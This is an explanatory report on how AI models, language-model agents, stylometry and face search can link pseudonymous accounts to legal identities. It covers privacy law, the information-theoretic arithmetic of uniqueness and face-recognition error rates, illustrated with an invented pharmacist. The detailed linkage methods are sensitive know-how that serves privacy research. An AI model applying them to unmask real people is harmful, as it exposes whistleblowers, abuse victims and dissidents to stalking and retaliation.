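# Multimodal AI models and the deanonymisation of pseudonymous people

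## What links a pseudonym, a face and a legal name

Deanonymisation means finding the legal identity of someone who has withheld it. A legal identity is the name and official details that others can use to find that person offline. Deanonymisation has usually been slow because an investigator had to read everything the person had posted, notice small clues, hunt for photographs and check each guess against other records. AI models that process both images and text can now do parts of this job, though they do some parts much better than others.

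A pseudonym is a lasting name, such as a username, that links a person's posts without being their legal name, whereas nothing ties one anonymous comment to the next. *Anonymous Expression in an Online Community for Women in China* (2022) defines anonymous expression as interacting online without identifying markers such as a birth name or an age. *Mitigating Barriers to Public Social Interaction with Meronymous Communication* (2024) describes pseudonymity as the use of a consistent but non-identifying persona. Some people also adopt a temporary pseudonym for a single sensitive conversation, to keep it separate from their established one. A consistent pseudonym lets a person build a reputation and make friends, but it also leaves them more exposed, because an investigator can study ten years of posts under one username together, compared with a few sentences in an anonymous comment.

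### Who uses pseudonyms, and who tries to see through them

Many people use pseudonyms for ordinary reasons. In interviews about online abuse for *Victim-Centred Abuse Investigations and Defenses for Social Media Platforms* (2025), every participant who played online games did so under a pseudonym. One of them had met no abuse there but still chose a pseudonym partly because the setting was toxic. Another participant, who had received serious threats on Facebook, avoided real names because they make a person easier to identify. Others have more to lose if they are identified. *Deep Dive into Anonymity* (2018) lists whistleblowers, news sources and people discussing subjects that carry a stigma offline among those protected by anonymity. Hamilton (2024), in *Safer Digital Intimacy For Sex Workers And Beyond*, cites an estimate that one person in 200 has done sex work, and describes the stalking,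 harassment and violence that sex workers must guard against. Hamilton adds that LGBTQIA people may keep separate personas to hide their sexuality or gender identity from people who might endanger them.

Some of these people already treat showing their faces online as a risk. *SoK* (2021), a review of research on people at heightened risk online, reports that some women in South Asia chose neutral profile pictures, such as flowers, to stop others from using their photographs for abuse. Some transgender people, especially activists, did the same.

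Pseudonyms also have drawbacks. People who use them to seek support on the forum site Reddit protect their identities, but *Losing One's Story* (2023) found that they lose some of their power to defend their version of events when strangers dispute it. Abusers can also use pseudonyms to hide their identities as easily as victims can.

Some people have a good claim to know who is behind a pseudonym. A fraud victim wants the name of whoever took the money, police want a suspect, and a journalist may want to know who runs an influential account. Employers look for the author of an embarrassing post, and stalkers look for someone who has cut off contact. All of them can use the same techniques. The participants in *Victim-Centred Abuse Investigations and Defenses for Social Media Platforms* often knew their abusers personally, as friends or colleagues, and some gathered information about them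 on the same platforms. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) built automated systems that identify people from their writing. According to The Decoder's *AI can link fake online names to real identities in minutes*, they warn that states could use such systems against dissidents and journalists, companies could link forum posts to customer profiles, and criminals could tailor frauds to their targets.

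A government can often get the name more directly by demanding it from the company that runs the platform. In November 2026 four social media users sued over federal grand jury subpoenas that sought their identities from Bluesky, X and Meta. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which is bringing the case, alleges in *Lawsuit Alleges Sprawling Federal Grand Jury Investigation into Anonymous ICE Critics Online* (2026) that the government is retaliating against critics of its immigration enforcement. The ACLU puts the number of such subpoenas in the dozens, according to The Free Speech Center's *ACLU seeks court order blocking Trump administration's efforts to unmask ICE critics* (2026). In *A List of ICE Subpoenas to Tech Companies*, Trujillo (2026) says his list of the immigration agency's demands is probably an undercount, since they typically surface only when a user is notified and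 goes to court, or when a company reports them. Still, a subpoena leaves a record that somebody can challenge, whereas a searcher who works out the name from public posts notifies no one.

### Four separate links

Linking a username to a legal name takes several inferences, and each can fail on its own. Wenna Tarrick, an invented example, is a hospital pharmacist who writes as "tidepool" on a forum for health workers about dangerous shortcuts on her ward. She also posts photographs on a birdwatching site as "greyheron". Neither account carries her name, and she has told nobody that both are hers.

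Linking one account to another depends on shared details. For example, an account with bird photographs and an account with posts about a hospital might both have complaints about the same cancelled ferry, no posts from the same fortnight, and the same misspelling of one word. A reader who concludes that one person writes both has made a linkage, the general term for establishing that two records, accounts or images belong to the same person. The reader still has no name, but can now use the bird photographs as evidence about whoever wrote the hospital posts.

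One of those photographs shows a woman at a harbour with binoculars. To link the account to her face, the searcher has to decide that she is greyheron and not a friend whom greyheron photographed, and the image alone may not be enough to tell. Many accounts never show their owner, so this link doesn't exist for them.

Linking the woman's face to her legal name requires another picture of her, published with a caption that names her, like the one on the hospital's staff page. Face search, which looks through a large collection of photographs for other pictures of the same face, might find it. The searcher must then judge whether the two faces match and trust that the hospital captioned the right employee. If the match and the caption are both correct, the searcher has identified her.

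Tarrick's former partner already knows her legal name, her face, her town and the way she tells a story, and he wants to find out what she writes and where. To find her hidden account, he has to pick one author out of everyone on a forum, but he knows far more about her than a stranger would. This matters because many of the abusers in those interviews already knew their victims.

A searcher doesn't need all four links. If tidepool's posts describe enough of a career, a searcher can go from the account to a professional profile without seeing a face. Lermen and colleagues test three kinds of search using text alone: from an account to its owner's identity, from a known identity to an unknown account, and between accounts of the same person. They match these to different threats, including doxxing (publishing someone's identity or private details against their will) and stalking.

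When a searcher needs several links in a row, the chance of a mistake grows with each one. Suppose the judgements that tie tidepool to greyheron, greyheron to the woman at the harbour, and that woman to the staff page each have a 90% chance of being right, and that their errors are independent. The chance that the whole chain is right is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. Independent clues can raise that figure. The staff page lists Tarrick as a pharmacist, and tidepool writes about dispensing drugs, which makes it more likely that they are the same person.

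### Practical obscurity

Everything the searcher used about Tarrick was public. The work of finding the pieces and seeing that they belonged together had protected her. Lawyers call privacy that depends on this effort "practical obscurity". Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) describe it in economic terms in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, writing that the average person "was never worth the effort of an investigation".

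In the United States the phrase has had legal force since 1989, when the Supreme Court decided *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. Journalists had used the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal records, to request a man's "rap sheet", the federal government's compilation of his arrests and convictions. The Court held that compiling this information affects privacy, even though, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press has pointed out, the individual events were already public at county level. The US Department of Justice's guidance on the case quotes the Court's description of a rap sheet as a compilation of "otherwise hard-to-obtain information". Where the subject is a private citizen and the record reveals nothing about the government's own conduct, agencies may withhold such records as a category, without weighing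 each request. This makes access harder for reporters, who may be unable to show that a record would expose official conduct until they have read it.

Courts apply a related idea, the "mosaic theory", to the police. As Paleka and colleagues summarise it, the long-term gathering of individually observable facts, such as a person's movements, counts as a search under the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches by the state. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), police investigating a robbery in effect deanonymised phone users in stages. They obtained a warrant for Google's records of phones within 150 metres of a credit union. Google first gave them location data without names for every phone there within half an hour of the crime. Officers narrowed the list and received two hours of movements for the remaining phones, then identifying information for three users. The US Supreme Court went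 further than the mosaic theory, holding that acquiring such data is a search even when it covers only a short period. It observed that the technology let police reconstruct people's movements "with no real effort". The vote was six to three, and Macdonald (2026), in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail*, notes that the decision does not ban police access.

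These American rules limit how the state keeps records and investigates, but they do not stop a private person from comparing Tarrick's posts.

European data protection law applies to private companies. In 2010 a Spanish man complained that a Google search for his name led to two newspaper pages from 1998, which announced a property auction connected with his social security debts. He had settled the matter years before. Spain's data protection authority rejected his complaint against the newspaper, which had published the notices on a ministry's order, but upheld the one against Google. Google argued that he should take any request to the publisher, who had made the information public and could judge whether it was lawful. In *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union sided with the authority. The judges reasoned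 that a search on a person's name gives anyone a "structured overview" of facts that would otherwise be impossible or very difficult to connect, and that this intrusion is separate from the original publication and can be worse.

Google therefore had to remove such links from the results for a person's name when the information had become inadequate, irrelevant or excessive, even if the page itself was lawful and stayed online. The person need not show that the link causes harm. As a rule, this right outweighs both the search company's commercial interest and the public's interest in finding the page, though it may not for someone with a role in public life. Removing the link makes the newspaper page harder to find, but people can still reach it in other ways. The judgment also dealt only with searches for a person's name, whereas someone trying to identify tidepool starts with a pseudonym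 and perhaps a photograph.

Both legal traditions assume that combining identifying details is hard unless an institution has already done it. Lermen and colleagues argue that language models invalidate this assumption mainly by lowering the cost, since their systems use clues that a skilled investigator would also recognise. Paleka and colleagues report that AI agents matched professional investigators at one-eighteenth of the price.

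### Models, embeddings and agents

A large language model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to continue a passage, which lets it answer questions, summarise and draw inferences. A vision-language model takes images as well as text and answers in text. One part, the encoder, turns the picture into lists of numbers that the rest of the model processes alongside the question. Such a model could describe the woman in the harbour photograph, read the name on a boat and suggest what kind of coast this is. It needs no index of faces to do this, unlike a face-search service, which compares one face with a stored collection.

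The comparison relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent faces, images or texts, arranged so that similar items lie close together. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the harbour photograph is (0.9, 0.1), the staff portrait is (0.8, 0.2) and a stranger's picture is (0.1, 0.9), the distance between the harbour photograph and the staff portrait is √(0.1² + 0.1²), about 0.14. The distance between the harbour photograph and the stranger's picture is √(0.8² + 0.8²), about 1.13. The search program measures the distance from the query to every item in the candidate pool, the set of people or accounts it searches, and returns the nearest. With text embeddings, it can compare tidepool's posts with greyheron's in the same way. The program returns a nearest item even when the right person is not in the pool.

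An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as web search. It writes a query, reads the results and chooses what to search for next until it finds an answer or stops without one. An embedding search can supply one link, while an agent can in principle try every link in turn and go back when a clue on the staff page contradicts something tidepool wrote.

### Precision, recall and abstention

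A system that names people can name the wrong person or miss someone it could have found, and a single overall score would hide the difference. For example, a system might try to identify the owners of 100 pseudonymous accounts, 80 of whom are in the candidate pool. It names an owner for 50 accounts, 45 of them correctly, and abstains (declines to answer) on the other 50. Precision is the share of named matches that are correct, here 45 out of 50, or 90%. Recall is the share of findable owners whom the system correctly names, here 45 out of 80, or 56%.

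If the system instead has to answer every time, and gets 60 right and 40 wrong, recall rises to 75% and precision falls to 60%. Operators control this trade-off by setting how confident the system must be before it offers a name. A marketing company might tolerate 60% precision, but someone relying on the system to accuse a named pharmacist of leaking hospital secrets would accuse the wrong person four times in ten.

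Lermen and colleagues collected 338 accounts on the technology forum Hacker News whose owners had openly linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the direct identifiers and had an AI agent try to recover the names. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and abstained on 86 (the published counts leave one account unexplained). Precision was 226 out of 251, or 90%, and recall was 226 out of 338, or 67%. The researchers caution that people who once linked their accounts openly are easier to identify than most pseudonymous users.

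Every account in that experiment belonged to someone in the candidate pool, which is rarely true outside a laboratory. Suppose a searcher checks 1,000 accounts, of which only ten belong to people in the pool. The system correctly identifies all ten, a recall of 100%, but it also names someone for 5% of the other 990, or about 50 accounts. About 50 of the 60 accounts it has named are therefore attributed to people who did not write the posts, which gives a precision of about 17%.

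## How a few details single out one person

Every fact a person reveals reduces the number of people they could be. Information theory measures this reduction in bits, where one bit halves the number of candidates. A detail that applies to a fraction p of people carries −log₂ p bits, so a fact true of one person in eight carries three bits. Reducing the world's 8 billion people to one takes about 33 bits, hence the popular saying that 33 bits identify anyone on Earth.

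Rare details carry more bits of identifying information than common ones. The digital rights group EFF calculated, using the world population of 2007, that living in ZIP code (US postcode) 90210 in Beverly Hills, which had 21,733 residents, carries 18.2 bits. Living in ZIP code 40203 in Louisville, Kentucky, which had 452 residents, carries 23.8 bits.

Suppose Tarrick, the invented pharmacist who posts as tidepool, lives in a city of 1 million people, and her posts reveal the city, her occupation, her sex and her birthday (day and month, but not year). Picking one person out of a million takes 19.9 bits of information. If one resident in 1,000 is a pharmacist, her occupation supplies 10.0 bits and leaves 1,000 candidates. One person in 730 shares her birthday and sex, which supply another 9.5 bits and leave about 1.4 candidates.

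That figure is an average over all such combinations, some of which fit nobody and some of which fit several people. Tarrick's combination fits at least one person, herself, and has a 1 in 730 chance of fitting each of the other 999 pharmacists. The chance that it fits none of them is (729/730)⁹⁹⁹, or about 25%. The searcher is close but will probably need another clue.

This arithmetic also assumes that the details are independent, meaning that knowing one does not change the odds of another. Suppose instead that 900 of the 1,000 pharmacists are women. Learning that tidepool is a woman then removes 100 candidates instead of 500, and an average of 2.5 female pharmacists share each birthday. The chance that Tarrick is the only match drops to about 8%. For a male pharmacist in the same city, sex removes 900 candidates, and the chance that he is the only match rises to about 76%. Adding up bits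 as if the details were independent would overstate the risk to Tarrick and understate the risk to the male pharmacist.

Cook estimates in *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* that ZIP code, sex and full date of birth together carry 29.7 bits of information, but warns that the sum assumes independence several times. Singling out one American takes between 28 and 29 bits, so in theory these three details could identify everyone in the country. Census data show that they single out most people but far from all.

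### Postcode, birth date and sex

In the 1990s the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney paid $20 for the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave the name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex of 54,805 voters. Many American states were then giving or selling hospital records to researchers and companies. The records had no names, but they often included ZIP code, birth date and sex, so anyone with both files could use those details to match names to diagnoses. Sweeney identified the medical information of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts, in this way, according to *How unique am I?*, a page from her own research group, the Data Privacy Lab.

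In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) used 1990 census data to estimate how many Americans could be singled out by a few details. The combination of ZIP code, sex and date of birth was likely to be unique for 87% of them, or 216 million out of 248 million. Replacing the ZIP code with the town cut the share to 53%, and using the county cut it to 18%.

The 87% figure is one of the best-known in privacy research, but it is probably too high. Golle repeated the exercise in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (2006) and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. He could not explain the difference because he lacked details of Sweeney's methods, but he suspected that the way the 1990 census tabulated ages by ZIP code had played a part.

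Sweeney's counting rule probably explains much of it. For residents of one ZIP code aged 19 to 24, two sexes, 365 birthdays and six years of birth make 4,380 possible combinations. Sweeney counted everyone in the group as likely to be unique if it had 4,380 people or fewer, and no one if it had more. Some people must share a combination when there are more people than combinations. But some also share by chance when there are fewer, just as two people in a room of 30 usually have the same birthday. If 4,380 people were spread at random across 4,380 combinations, only about 37% of them would have a combination no one else had.

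Golle allowed for shared birthdays. If n residents of a ZIP code have the same sex and year of birth, and births fall evenly across the year, the expected proportion with a birthday unique in that group is (364/365)ⁿ⁻¹. In Golle's data, the typical American under 50 belonged to a group of about 200, for which the formula gives 58%.

Slightly less precise details single out far fewer people. Golle found that only 4.2% of Americans are unique in their ZIP code when the month and year of birth are known but not the day, and 0.2% when only the year is known. But people who are not unique may still be easy to identify. County, sex and full date of birth single out 14.8% of Americans but place 43.6% in a group of five or fewer, and a searcher with one more clue could often tell which member of the group is the right person.

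### Film ratings

Sweeney's matching works only if both files record the same details correctly. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) developed a method that tolerates mistakes. They tried it on data from Netflix, then a DVD rental company. In 2006, Netflix had published more than 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. It had removed the names and assured customers that they probably couldn't reliably identify even their own ratings.

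The searcher starts with a few films they know someone rated, along with the approximate ratings and dates. A program compares this list with every subscriber's record and raises a record's score for each film whose rating and date are close to those on the list. Each film's weight is 1 divided by the logarithm of the number of subscribers who rated it, so a film with 100 ratings counts two and a half times as much as one with 100,000.

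The program then checks whether the best match stands out. It subtracts the second-highest score from the highest and divides the difference by the standard deviation of all the scores, a measure of how widely they vary. Narayanan and Shmatikov called the result the eccentricity and required it to be at least 1.5. For example, if the standard deviation is 0.5, a best score of 4.0 and a runner-up of 2.5 give an eccentricity of 3, and the program reports the top-scoring record as the match. If the runner-up scores 3.6, the eccentricity is 0.8 and the program reports no match.

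The program had to be able to report no match because Netflix had published the records of only about one subscriber in eight, so the right record was often missing. To test this, the researchers ran the program once with a target's record in the data and again after deleting it. The program usually found the record the first time and reported no match the second.

Eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of the records, even if two were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68% of subscribers. Dates helped a lot, but a searcher without any could still single out 84% of subscribers by knowing six out of eight films outside the 500 most popular.

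These tests drew their clues from the Netflix data itself. For a more realistic trial, Narayanan and Shmatikov collected public ratings from the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people often post under their real names. The site's terms restricted automated collection, so they sampled only a few dozen users. The program matched two of them to Netflix records, with eccentricities of about 28 and 15, while nearly everyone else scored no more than 2. Nobody confirmed the two matches, but such wide margins are very unlikely to be coincidence. The researchers call this a proof of concept because the sample was too small to show what share of IMDb users the program could match.

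One of the matched records contained ratings that the user had not made public, including some for films about politics, religion and gay life. Narayanan and Shmatikov also point out that once someone's Netflix record has been exposed, it can link them to a new pseudonymous account where they discuss the same films.

### Places, times and writing style

People's movements single them out even more easily. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) analysed 15 months of phone records from 1.5 million people. Each point in a record gave the hour and the antenna the phone was using, and four points were enough to single out 95% of the people. Blurring the data helped little, because the share of unique people fell only as roughly the one-tenth power of the resolution. Making the data ten times coarser would therefore reduce that share by about a fifth.

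The 95% figure depends on how much a phone network records about its customers. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points single out nearly 75% of people in phone data from Shenzhen, China, and that more points never raise the share much above 80%. Only 37% of those users were frequent callers.

When an account reveals no places or dates, a searcher can still compare writing style. One person writes "since" where another writes "because". Each such habit carries less than one bit of identifying information, but a long text contains many of them. Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012), in *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, tested how well these habits identify an author in a pool of 100,000 blogs. Earlier research had rarely used more than a few hundred authors.

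Narayanan's blog post *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012) explains the procedure. The researchers converted each post into about 1,200 numbers, such as the frequency of capitalised words or of particular grammatical structures. They left out words that reveal the topic, so that the program could not simply match one cookery blog to another. They then removed three posts from a blog and tested whether the program could identify which of the 100,000 blogs they had come from.

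The program's first guess was right 20% of the time, compared with 0.001% for a random guess, and in 35% of cases the right blog was among its top 20. When the program could abstain, more than 80% of the guesses it made were right, but it found the right blog in only about 10% of all cases, half as often as before. A searcher could start with the list of 20 and check each candidate's town, interests and posting times by hand.

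That test was easier than identifying a pseudonymous writer from their other work, because it compared posts with text from the same blog. In a harder test, the researchers found about 2,000 pairs of blogs, each pair listed on one person's Google profile, and tested whether the program could find the second blog from the first. Accuracy fell to about 12%. Allowing the program to abstain raised precision above 50% but again halved recall. As in the Hacker News experiment, the right answer was always in the pool. Narayanan also noted that authors who deliberately changed their style seemed able to avoid being identified.

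### Unique but not yet named

A unique record can be tied to a name only if a second source lists the same details beside the name, covers the right person and is accurate, so these percentages are not the share of people a stranger could name. Even if Tarrick is the only female pharmacist in her city with her birthday, that helps only a searcher who can get a list of the city's pharmacists and their birthdays, and the hospital's staff page doesn't give birthdays.

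Critics have accused privacy advocates of skipping this step. In 2011, a member of the US Congress wrote that 33 bits are all it takes to identify someone. *33 Bits of Nonsense* (2011), from the technology think tank ITIF, responded that people were misusing the figure to argue that virtually all information is personally identifiable. The Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* called Sweeney's work important but denied that it discredits the practice of removing identifiers from data.

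Sweeney's team measured this gap directly by examining 1,130 profiles from the Personal Genome Project, whose volunteers share their genetic and health data. About 579 of them had given their ZIP code, date of birth and sex. Using voter rolls and other public records, the team put names to 241 of these, or 42% (Schneier, 2013, *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*). The project confirmed that 97% of the names were right if nicknames counted as matches, and the Data Privacy Lab gives a range of 84% to 97%. Even at the top of that range, the team correctly named about 40% of the volunteers who had given all three details. That is well below the 63% of Americans whom Golle found to be unique, which gives the critics some support, but it is still a large share of people whose profiles carried no name.

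Another objection is that someone can be unique in a dataset without being unique in the population. If a dataset covers 1% of a country and includes only one 40-year-old beekeeper, there may be a hundred others outside it. Khaled El Emam, a researcher on health data, and colleagues argued for this reason that studies of small datasets exaggerate the danger. They estimated that in a dataset of about 20 million people, four points would single out only about 1% of them.

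Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested this with three months of phone records from a million people. With three location points per person, the share of unique people fell only from 98% to 93% as the dataset grew from 100,000 people to a million. With four points, it was still 98% at a million. El Emam's method for estimating uniqueness from a sample assumes that everyone is either unique or has exactly one double, which gives the lowest possible estimate. From a sample of 200,000 people with two points each, it predicted that 30% would be unique among a million, but the real figure was about 70%.

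For a country of 60 million, Farzanehfar and colleagues' model predicts that four points would single out 93% of people. The model's estimates seem slightly high, because it puts the share at around 99% for 20 million people, above the 98% measured for one million, and adding people can't raise the share who are unique. A minimum can be calculated without the model. Uniqueness falls more and more slowly as a dataset grows, so extending the last measured slope in a straight line gives a lower limit. For 60 million people, that limit is 22% with four points and 87% with five, provided that people move independently of one another. El Emam's 1% is therefore far too low for location data, though the true figure for four points could lie anywhere in a wide range. The study doesn't supply the missing names either, and to find them a searcher would need four times and places from a source such as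 someone's geotagged posts.

### Forecasting success in a larger crowd

Statisticians can estimate in several ways whether a person who is unique in a sample is also unique in the whole population. Some methods fit a copula, a model of how traits such as age and occupation vary together, and use it to infer the traits of people outside the sample. These methods need a sample of the data and suit only simple tables such as census records.

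*A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) describes a method for forecasting "correctness", the share of people whom a searcher would match to the right record, using only the results of small tests. If four people have identical details, the searcher has to guess among them, so each counts as 25% identified. The forecast depends on the entropy, which is the average number of bits of information the details carry, and on "tail complexity", which describes how the population divides between common and rare combinations of details.

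The 33-bit rule leaves out the second quantity. The rule would be sound if every combination of details were equally common, but an average of 33 bits can come from a few very revealing combinations and many ordinary ones. According to Rocher and colleagues, details that carry an average of 40 bits could identify 99% of the world's population or only 45%, depending on the tail.

To make a forecast, the researchers find the two values that best fit the small tests and then extend the curve. For example, a technique that identifies 99% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000 should identify about 21% in a group of 10,000. They checked the method against 476 sets of results. When they forecast for a population ten times larger than the one tested, the typical error was about 5 percentage points for exact matching of details such as birth dates, and about 10 points for techniques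 that learn to recognise faces, writing or movements from imperfect examples.

A face can probably identify someone in a much larger crowd than writing style can. A program that identified authors by their style did well with small groups, but its forecast accuracy dropped quickly beyond 100 to 1,000 people. Rocher and colleagues conclude that it could pick a commenter out of a small set of known forum members, but that among all of a country's internet users it might find only a few people with unusual styles or topics. They forecast that Google's FaceNet, a face recognition system, would correctly match 62% of people from a single photograph in a collection of all 7.53 billion human faces.

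The 62% is a rough estimate, extrapolated more than 7,000-fold from tests on a million faces. When the researchers extrapolated only 1,000-fold, errors for this kind of technique averaged 23 points. The forecast also assumes that everyone's picture is in the collection. The contrast with writing is more certain than the exact figure. A low average rate doesn't guarantee safety, since a technique that identifies only 5% of people may identify the same distinctive individuals every time.

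### Why most pseudonymous accounts escaped

Despite decades of such results, pseudonymous accounts remained largely unaffected. Lermen and colleagues, who compare language models with an adapted version of the Netflix method, attribute this to the older attacks needing either structured data, in which each kind of fact has its own labelled place, or a great deal of work by skilled investigators.

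A voter list has a column for date of birth, the Netflix data had a separate entry for each film, and a phone record gives the hour and the antenna, but a forum post has no such structure. In a single paragraph, tidepool might complain about a cancelled ferry, mention a colleague's retirement party and recall the winter after she qualified. Before a program like Narayanan and Shmatikov's could use these details, somebody would have to read the post, pick out the facts that might identify her and estimate her age from that winter. They would then have to do the same for each person she might be.

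Stylometry, the analysis of writing style, works on ordinary prose, but it needs a second text by the same author, and that text must be signed if the searcher wants a name. Tarrick may never have published anything under her name. Even if she has, an article in a hospital newsletter may have little in common with a late-night forum post, and the blog experiment showed how much accuracy falls when the setting changes. An investigator could work around these gaps by hand, but few accounts were worth the effort.

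## How face search finds a name from a photograph

People are much easier to recognise across settings by their face than by their writing style. The woman with binoculars at the harbour looks much the same in her hospital portrait, so a program can match the two pictures even if they have nothing else in common. Whether the match leads to her name depends on how many other faces the program searches and what else is on the page with the matching picture.

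### From pixels to a web page

A face search begins with a detector, a program that looks for faces in the photograph. It can miss a face that is small, turned away or partly hidden, and many profile pictures show something other than a face, such as a dog or a sunset. *Face Recognition and Privacy in the Age of Augmented Reality* (Acquisti, Gross and Stutzman, 2014) reports that a commercial detector found a face in only 38% of about 275,000 Facebook profile pictures.

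The next step is alignment, in which the program locates landmarks such as the eyes, then rotates, scales and crops the picture to put them in standard positions. Without this, a tilted head could look like a different face. Sometimes a person has to help. In the UK National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of software used by British police, staff marked the eyes by hand in 28 photographs whose first results looked wrong.

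A neural network then converts the aligned face into a list of numbers called an embedding. Engineers train the network on many pictures of each person, adjusting it until it produces similar embeddings for pictures of the same person but not for pictures of different people. A face-search service converts every face in its index in advance, so a new search only has to convert one picture.

To find the nearest neighbours, the program scores the new embedding against the stored ones. Many systems use cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two embeddings a and b:

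similarity(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. The score is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. With the two-number embeddings from earlier, the harbour photograph (0.9, 0.1) and the staff portrait (0.8, 0.2) score 0.74 / (0.906 × 0.825), or 0.99. The harbour photograph and the stranger's picture (0.1, 0.9) score 0.22. Real scores for two pictures of the same person are often much lower than 0.99, and each system has its own scale.

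The operator can set a threshold, and the program discards any match that scores below it. *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two ways of working. In "investigation", there is no threshold, and a person examines a ranked list of candidates. In "identification", the program reports only the matches that score above the threshold.

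The index stores the address of the page where each picture appeared, so the searcher still has to find the name there. A caption may list four people without making clear who is who. In an experiment by Acquisti and colleagues, one participant predicted that his privacy settings would keep the researchers from finding him, but the program found him in a photograph on a friend's profile. A searcher who copied the name at the top of that page would have identified him as his friend.

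### Error rates in government tests

NIST calls unlocking a phone "one-to-one" matching, because the software checks a face against one stored face. Face search is "one-to-many", because the software checks a face against a collection of stored faces, called the gallery. In one-to-many tests, the miss rate is the share of searches for someone in the gallery that fail to return that person. The false-positive rate is the share of searches for someone outside the gallery that return a match.

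According to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024), software from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, at a false-positive rate of 0.001. Those rates mean 15 misses in 10,000 searches for people in the gallery and ten wrong matches in 10,000 searches for people outside it. A year earlier, the French company Idemia had reached 99.88% accuracy in a test with 12 million mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it ranked first in NIST's latest mugshot tests and had cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. The announcement gave no error rates.

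Police and border officials take most of those photographs under controlled conditions, whereas people on social media post selfies. The National Physical Laboratory included selfies when it tested the police software, made by Cognitec. It reused a 2022 Metropolitan Police collection of photographs of 401 volunteers. It searched for the volunteers among about 180,000 reference images, nearly all of them police custody photographs. Without a threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, including 1,014 of the 1,015 that used selfies. The pictures were sharp and large, with about 200 pixels between the eyes.

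Without a threshold, though, every search for someone who is not in the gallery also returns candidates, all of them wrong. Raising the threshold removes these false matches and loses some true ones, as the National Physical Laboratory's results show when converted to rates per 1,000 searches:

| Threshold | False matches per 1,000 searches for people outside the gallery | Misses per 1,000 searches for people in the gallery |
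|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 326 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 131 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 27 | 10 |
| 0.85 | 2 | 26 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 81 |

Police tend to choose a setting that misses few people. The UK government's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* reports that the police setting finds over 99% of true matches. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where at least 2.7% of searches for a person who is not in the database produce a false match. Police officers then review the candidates, which a private searcher might not do.

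### Searching a billion faces

A gallery of 180,000 is tiny compared with the web. If a system wrongly matches two different people at a rate f per comparison, a search of N images produces an average of N × f false matches. At a rate of one in a million, a search of a billion images would produce an average of 1,000 false matches. If the index also contained five pictures of Tarrick and the program found them all, they would be five of 1,005 results, a precision of about 0.5%. True matches usually score higher than false ones, so hers would probably be near the top, but the searcher would still have to decide how far down the list to look.

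If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match in a gallery of N faces is 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ, where f is the false match rate for a single comparison. When f is one in a million, that chance is 2.7% for a college with 27,000 faces, 16% for a gallery of 180,000, and practically 100% for a billion images. A clue about where someone lives or studies therefore makes a face match much more reliable, because the searcher can use a smaller gallery.

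Good systems make fewer than one false match per million comparisons. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, the false-positive rate at a threshold of 0.80 was 2.7%, which is about one false match per 6.6 million comparisons. At that rate, a search of a billion images would return about 150 false matches. At a threshold of 0.85, it would return roughly ten. The laboratory saw no false matches at 0.90, but 3,914 searches of a small gallery are too few to show what would happen on the web.

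In a gallery of 12 million, NEC's false-positive rate of one search in 1,000 amounts to one false match in 12 billion comparisons. At the same rate per comparison, about one in 12 searches for an absent person would return a false match in a collection of a billion images. Across 70 billion images, a search would return about six false matches on average. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that some police searches already cover collections of that size. These projections assume that web pictures are as good as the test pictures and that false matches are evenly spread. In practice, false matches cluster, since one look-alike with 40 photographs online can produce 40 of them.

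A larger gallery contains closer look-alikes. Argueta and colleagues used ArcFace, a widely used face recognition model, to search galleries of police photographs for eight men after removing every picture of them. The best match was therefore always the wrong person, and its average cosine similarity to the target rose from 0.18 in a gallery of 500 images to 0.25 in one of 5,000 and 0.41 in one of 24,000.

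The researchers then tested whether people would notice the mistake. They had 104 university students study several pictures of a man and then try to pick him out of a lineup of six. Students chose the look-alike 8% or 9% of the time when he came from either of the two smaller galleries, and 20% of the time when he came from the largest. Students who picked anyone were also more confident when the look-alike came from the largest gallery than when he came from the 5,000-image one. The study used only eight targets, all Black men, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the result suggests that human review becomes less reliable when the index is large, which is also when it is most needed.

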